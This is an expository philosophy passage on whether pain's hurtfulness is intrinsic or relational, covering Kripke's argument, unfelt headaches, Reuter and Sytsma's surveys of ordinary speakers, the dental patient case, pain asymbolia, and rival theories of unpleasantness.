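Most experiments on unconscious sensory quality concern vision, where a relational analysis is easiest to accept. An unconscious perception of a blue disc still registers the disc's colour, which is the function of perception. A toothache also registers something about the tooth, but hurting seems to be what makes it a toothache. If a toothache hurts only because the person is aware of it, there could be toothaches that don't hurt, and perhaps people who hurt without having any ache. Thomas Reid would have rejected both possibilities. He wrote in 1785 that a pain and the feeling of it "cannot be disjoined, even in imagination" (quoted in Reuter and Sytsma 2018, *Unfelt pain*).

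### Kripke's argument

Saul Kripke built an argument on this conviction in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in 1970. He was attacking the theory that pains are brain states, and he used the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as his example of such a state. His argument runs as follows:

1. Heat is the motion of molecules, and if two things are really one, they could not have existed apart.
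2. Yet it seems that there could have been molecular motion without heat.
3. We can explain this appearance. We pick out heat by the sensation it causes in us, so what we are really imagining is molecular motion that causes no such sensation. There would still be heat in that situation, but nobody would feel it.
4. It also seems that C-fibres could have fired without any pain.
5. We can't explain this appearance in the same way, because a situation in which nobody feels pain contains no pain, and whatever feels like pain is pain.
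6. So we have no reason to dismiss the appearance, and pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

In Kripke's words, we pick out pain "by its immediate phenomenological quality", whereas we pick out heat by an effect it happens to have on us.

If step 5 is right, being felt is essential to pain. But an essential property need not be intrinsic, and being felt might still consist in a relation, namely the sufferer's awareness of an ache. To get from Kripke's argument to the intrinsic view, we would also have to show that feeling a pain is not a relation of this kind.

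The argument is also awkward for intrinsic theorists who are physicalists, such as Papineau, because, if sound, it would show that the feeling of pain is not a brain state. As with the Mary argument, they have to reject the intuition that experience is separate from the brain while trusting the intuition that hurting is not a relation.

### The unnoticed headache

David Armstrong denied that pains must be felt. He argued in 1963 that if a pain and the awareness of it are distinct, the pain could exist without the awareness. An unfelt state that was otherwise like a pain would then deserve to be called a pain.

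Suppose you have a headache one afternoon, but a friend calls with exciting news, and for twenty minutes you don't notice any pain. You might later say that the headache lasted all afternoon. On Rosenthal's theory, this could be literally true, because the state with the aching quality continues during the call, though there is nothing it is like for you to be in it while you are unaware of it. The transitivity principle implies that this state is not *conscious*, but doesn't settle whether it is a pain.

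Dretske wrote that if you are too distracted to be aware of your headache, your head doesn't hurt during that time and you are not in pain. On his view, only the cause of the pain continues, such as tense muscles and the nerve signals they produce. Someone who thinks we can have experiences we are not aware of could say instead that your head kept hurting while you were distracted, but you paid no attention to it.

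Your behaviour during the call doesn't show whether you had a pain you didn't feel. You might rub your temples while you talk, and someone absorbed in a film might keep their weight off a sore ankle. An unconscious pain could explain such behaviour, but so could nerve signals that never amount to a pain, or a faint pain that you feel but forget at once.

William Lycan thinks the dispute over unfelt pain arises from an ambiguity in the word "pain." It sometimes means a first-order representation of damage, which can go unnoticed, and sometimes means that representation together with awareness of it, which makes "unfelt pain" a contradiction. He may well be right about the word, but distinguishing its two meanings does not settle whether the unnoticed representation has the same aching quality as a headache you feel.

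### What ordinary speakers say

Many philosophers who deny that there are unfelt pains say that common sense supports their view. Christopher Hill imagined an injured soldier who is in severe pain but doesn't feel it, because something has gone wrong with his brain's mechanisms of attention. Everyone Hill asked thought the idea absurd.

Reuter and Sytsma tested such claims in 17 surveys of more than 1,600 native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy. In one survey, a machine burns Sally's hand and she takes a painkiller. When a doctor presses the hand, she says it doesn't hurt, but the next morning it hurts again. In another, participants read George Orwell's account of being shot in the Spanish Civil War, in which his broken arm began to hurt only some time later. The table gives the share of participants who accepted that there was, or could be, an unfelt pain.

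| Case or question | People | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient absorbed in a book, film or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally's hand after the painkiller | 67 | 67.2% |
| Orwell before his arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel pain only after a battle | 57 | 70.2% |
| Soldier who dies before feeling any pain | 97 | 67.0% |
| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

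The case of the soldier who dies matters because in the other stories people might assume that a pain felt at one time also existed earlier or later. The answers also depended on the wording. When asked how many pains are felt, 46.1% of 204 people chose "all", the most common answer. But only 8.5% of another group said that when you have a pain, you feel it all of the time.

These results undermine the claim that everyone finds unfelt pain absurd. They are weaker evidence that people believe in an unfelt *mental* state. We say that someone has a cough even when they are not coughing, and respondents may similarly have meant that Sally had a condition that would make her hand hurt again. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively suggest that most people think of pains as being in the injured part of the body, not in the mind. If they are right, the surveys don't support Rosenthal's view either, because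 he takes unfelt pains to be mental states.

Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, doubt that people think of pain only as something bodily. They point out that many people accept unconscious mental states, as when someone discovers in therapy that they have always been jealous of their sister. They also wrote scenarios that separate pain from injury. In one, conjoined twins kick a rock with a leg they share, and one says it hurts but the other says it doesn't. In their early results, people responded to such scenarios as if pain were a mental state. They propose that the ordinary concept of pain has several strands, and that different situations bring out different ones. Liu (2023), in *The Polysemy View of Pain*, argues instead that words such as "ache" and "hurt" have two related senses, one mental and one bodily. Reuter himself has since defended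 a pluralist view of pain reports in *Pain Linguistics* (2022), written with Coninx and Willemsen.

Kripke could avoid the dispute about the word "pain" by restating his premise in terms of *hurting*. In one of Reuter and Sytsma's surveys, 90.2% of 51 people said that someone can have a pain that doesn't hurt for a period of time. They evidently distinguished having a pain from hurting, so their acceptance of unfelt pains does not show that they would accept unfelt hurting.

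### The dental patient

Kripke also claimed that whatever feels like pain is pain. Rosenthal's best-known counterexample is a dental patient who says the drilling hurts although the nerve is dead or anaesthetised. The usual explanation is that the patient is frightened, feels the drill's vibration, and takes the combination for pain. Once patients hear this explanation, they typically stop reporting pain when the drilling resumes, but they still remember the earlier drilling as painful.

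Rosenthal thinks that the patient's first-order states were fear and a sensation of vibration, but that the patient was aware of being in pain. If he is right, what it was like for the patient matched the mistaken awareness, and this is a real case of awareness misrepresenting first-order states.

Because the nerve was blocked, no signal of damage came from the tooth. The patient could still have been in pain, since people who have lost an arm can have pains that seem to be in the missing hand. Fear and the expectation of pain might have produced a real pain in the patient's brain, and the dentist's explanation might then have removed it by calming the patient rather than by correcting a mistake about it. Alternatively, the drilling may never have felt painful, and the frightened patient may have misdescribed it. The patient's memory of pain counts against this, though we can misremember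 experiences that we misdescribed at the time.

Rosenthal's reading fits the case, but so do the others. To support it, researchers would have to show that the brain activity underlying the sensory quality of pain was absent while the patient reported pain. They would need to identify that activity without assuming it is present whenever people say they hurt.

Ordinary speakers are more willing than Kripke was to accept that such mistakes are possible. Borg and colleagues describe a survey about Jenny, who is taking an experimental antidepressant and suddenly seems to feel a pain in her ankle. Nearly two-thirds of respondents agreed that she might have hallucinated the pain. But some may have meant only that nothing was wrong with her ankle, which could be true even if it really hurt.

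### Pain that does not bother people

So far "hurting" has covered both a pain's sensory quality, such as burning, stabbing or throbbing, and the unpleasantness that usually comes with it. The two can vary separately. Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites a 2013 study by Valentini and colleagues in which hypnotic suggestion seemed to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing the intensity of the sensation.

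Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the brain's insular cortex, seems to separate pain from its unpleasantness completely. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain 2014) summarises the main case studies, by Erwin Stengel and colleagues from 1928 onwards and Marcelo Berthier and colleagues in 1988. When doctors pricked or pinched the patients, or applied electric shocks or very hot water, most patients did not wince or become angry, and many left their hands where they were. Yet they said they felt pain. One said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". Another laughed, said that it hurt, and held out her hand for more.

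Bain notes that patients like those in Block's lobotomy example still wince and pull away from new pains. The operation may therefore have made them less anxious about pain without making it less unpleasant. Asymbolia is better evidence that people can have pain without unpleasantness, because people with the condition typically don't wince.

Nikola Grahek, who introduced asymbolia to philosophers, concluded that a normal pain has separable components and that patients with asymbolia lack the one that makes it unpleasant. But this doesn't explain why they also failed to react when experimenters came at them with hammers and knives, or warned them that something was about to hurt. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but didn't move, and was almost run over. People who have never been able to feel pain also lack unpleasant pain, yet they often try to avoid injury.

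Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolia patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. He therefore takes asymbolia to be evidence about how people relate to their pains, not about the intrinsic nature of pain. This explains why a patient ignores an oncoming lorry. It explains less clearly why the patient doesn't mind the pain, because a person who cared nothing for their body could still want an unpleasant feeling to stop.

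Bain combines the two accounts. He holds that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to one's body as *bad*, and that damage can strike people as bad only if they care about their bodies. In his analogy, two people see that a falling rock will break a vase, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid. On this view, asymbolic patients do not care about their bodies, which explains why their pains are not unpleasant and why they are indifferent to other threats. Bain's account explains the most of the three, but it depends on the claim that anyone who finds pain unpleasant cares about their body. He has to say this even of suicidal people, and Frédérique de Vignemont has offered other counterexamples. Klein, who also links pain to bodily care, replies in *Pain, care, and the body* that the counterexamples have little force.

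All three accounts assume that the patients really feel pain, which Griffith and Kind (2023) question in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. They point out that many of the patients also had aphasia, which affects the understanding of speech, and that what they said was inconsistent. One patient said that a pinprick hurt but that she didn't know what it really was, and suggested that her heart might be hurting. Two others said they remembered someone inflicting pain on them but had not felt it. Berthier's team found that an electric current first became painful at an average of 5.1 milliamperes for three patients and 3.9 for five healthy people. The patients could endure far more current than that, but the groups were too small to show that the patients' pain threshold was normal.

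Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some of the patients did not have aphasia, and that people whose pains had changed so strangely might well struggle to describe them. They add that similar reports are common elsewhere. Patients given morphine, for example, often say their pain is still there but no longer troubles them.

Griffith and Kind also argue that if pain is essentially a compound of sensation and unpleasantness, the sensation alone cannot be pain. Duval and Klein accept this but deny that pain has such an essence. Humans typically have kidneys, yet someone who has lost both is still human, and a pain might similarly lack one of pain's usual features. For the question of what pain's character consists in, whether the burning or stabbing quality remained without the unpleasantness matters more than whether we call the patients' experience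 pain. Together, the reports from patients with asymbolia and patients given morphine make it plausible that the quality did remain, but neither group is ideally placed to describe subtle changes in experience.

### Three accounts of unpleasantness

Ben Bramble thinks that every unpleasant experience involves the same distinctive feel, which makes it unpleasant whatever the subject wants. One objection is that a toothache, nausea and an embarrassing memory do not seem to feel alike. Bramble replies that the unpleasant feel permeates an experience rather than being a separate sensation, often in small amounts that are hard to pick out. This could be true, but it makes introspection a poor source of evidence for the theory. The theory also leaves it unclear why anyone should want such a feel to stop.

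Chris Heathwood explains unpleasantness by desire. Roughly, his view is:

A sensation is unpleasant ⇔ while having it, its subject wants, for its own sake, that this sensation not be occurring.

The words "for its own sake" exclude cases like wanting a faint smell of gas to stop only because gas is dangerous. Heathwood can easily explain why toothache and nausea are both unpleasant, because we can want very different sensations to stop. He can also say that asymbolic patients have the sensation without the desire. Unpleasantness is relational on this account, since a duplicate of the sensation would not be unpleasant if nobody wanted it to stop. The theory resembles a higher-order theory because the desire is about one's own sensation, but it has no empty cases because the sensation must actually be occurring. It also faces the familiar worry that newborns may be unable to have desires about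 their own mental states.

Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward hold that an unpleasant experience has a content like "Less of me!", a command directed at the experience itself. Klein had earlier suggested that a pain in a sprained ankle commands you to stop putting weight on it. But taking a painkiller, which is often the first thing people want to do, isn't a way of obeying that command. It is a way of obeying "Less of me!", and this account doesn't require a separate desire about the sensation. Like Brentano's mental act, the experience is directed at itself, so its unpleasantness need not depend on any *other* mental state. But the unpleasantness is still relational if the experience counts as a command only because of its effects on the rest of the mind.

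### Do we want pain to stop because it is unpleasant?

On Heathwood's account, a pain is unpleasant because we want it to stop. But Mitchell, in *Liking that it Hurts*, notes that we seem to want our pains to stop *because* they are unpleasant. If both were true, the explanation would be circular. Socrates raises the same sort of question in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

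A desire theorist can say that we want a pain to stop because of its sensory quality. Similarly, many people dislike coriander because of how it tastes, and their dislike may be what makes the taste unpleasant. This answer avoids the circularity, but asymbolia makes it less satisfying. If the patients' sensations still have their usual quality, that quality does not by itself explain why other people want the sensations to stop. The theorist can add that normal brains simply produce this desire. This explains well how we come to have the desire, but it leaves out the thought that the pain's awfulness gives us a *reason* to want it gone.

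Another reply is that unpleasantness belongs to the whole experience, which consists of the sensation and the desire for the sensation to stop. We might then want the whole experience to end because it is unpleasant. But that would be a further desire, and the original desire for the sensation to stop would still not be a response to unpleasantness.

Bramble's account gets the order right, because it makes the unpleasant feel independent of desire. Barlassina and Hayward's account does too, if the command causes us to want the pain to stop. But Bain argues in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012) that neither desires to stop a pain nor commands can explain how its unpleasantness gives us a reason to act. If a stranger shouts "Sit down!", the command alone gives you no reason to sit. Bain thinks the reason comes from the pain's representing the state of your body as bad. This explains why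 you would treat a sprained ankle, but it explains less well why you would take a painkiller for a headache you know is harmless.

The strong intuition that unpleasantness comes before desire therefore counts against the simple desire account, but not decisively. Theories that accept this intuition still have to explain why unpleasantness motivates us or gives us reasons.

### Whether pain's character could be mixed

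If sensory quality and unpleasantness are different features of pain, one could be intrinsic and the other relational. The burning quality of a burn might be intrinsic to the sensation, and unpleasant only because the person wants it to stop. Or burning might be the quality it is because of how it relates to stabbing, throbbing and itching, while its unpleasantness is an intrinsic feel of the kind Bramble describes. We can't tell from asymbolia which combination is right, because brain damage could remove an intrinsic feel as easily as a desire.

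Pain shows that a quality space built from discriminations would be incomplete. Suppose a patient with asymbolia and a healthy person could tell exactly the same stimuli apart. They would have the same sensory qualities on Rosenthal's account, but only the healthy person would suffer. A wholly relational account of pain would therefore have to include relations of another kind as well, perhaps to desires or to care for one's body.

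A defender of the mixed view must also explain how a relation to a desire could affect how a pain feels. Bain insists that a normal pain feels different from an asymbolic one. If the sensation is the same in both, the desire must itself contribute to how the whole experience feels, and the experience's phenomenal character would then include more than the sensation's intrinsic quality.

These accounts also differ on the unnoticed headache. On the desire account, the headache was not unpleasant during the phone call unless you unconsciously wanted it to stop. If unpleasantness is an intrinsic feel, you may have been suffering throughout the call without knowing it.
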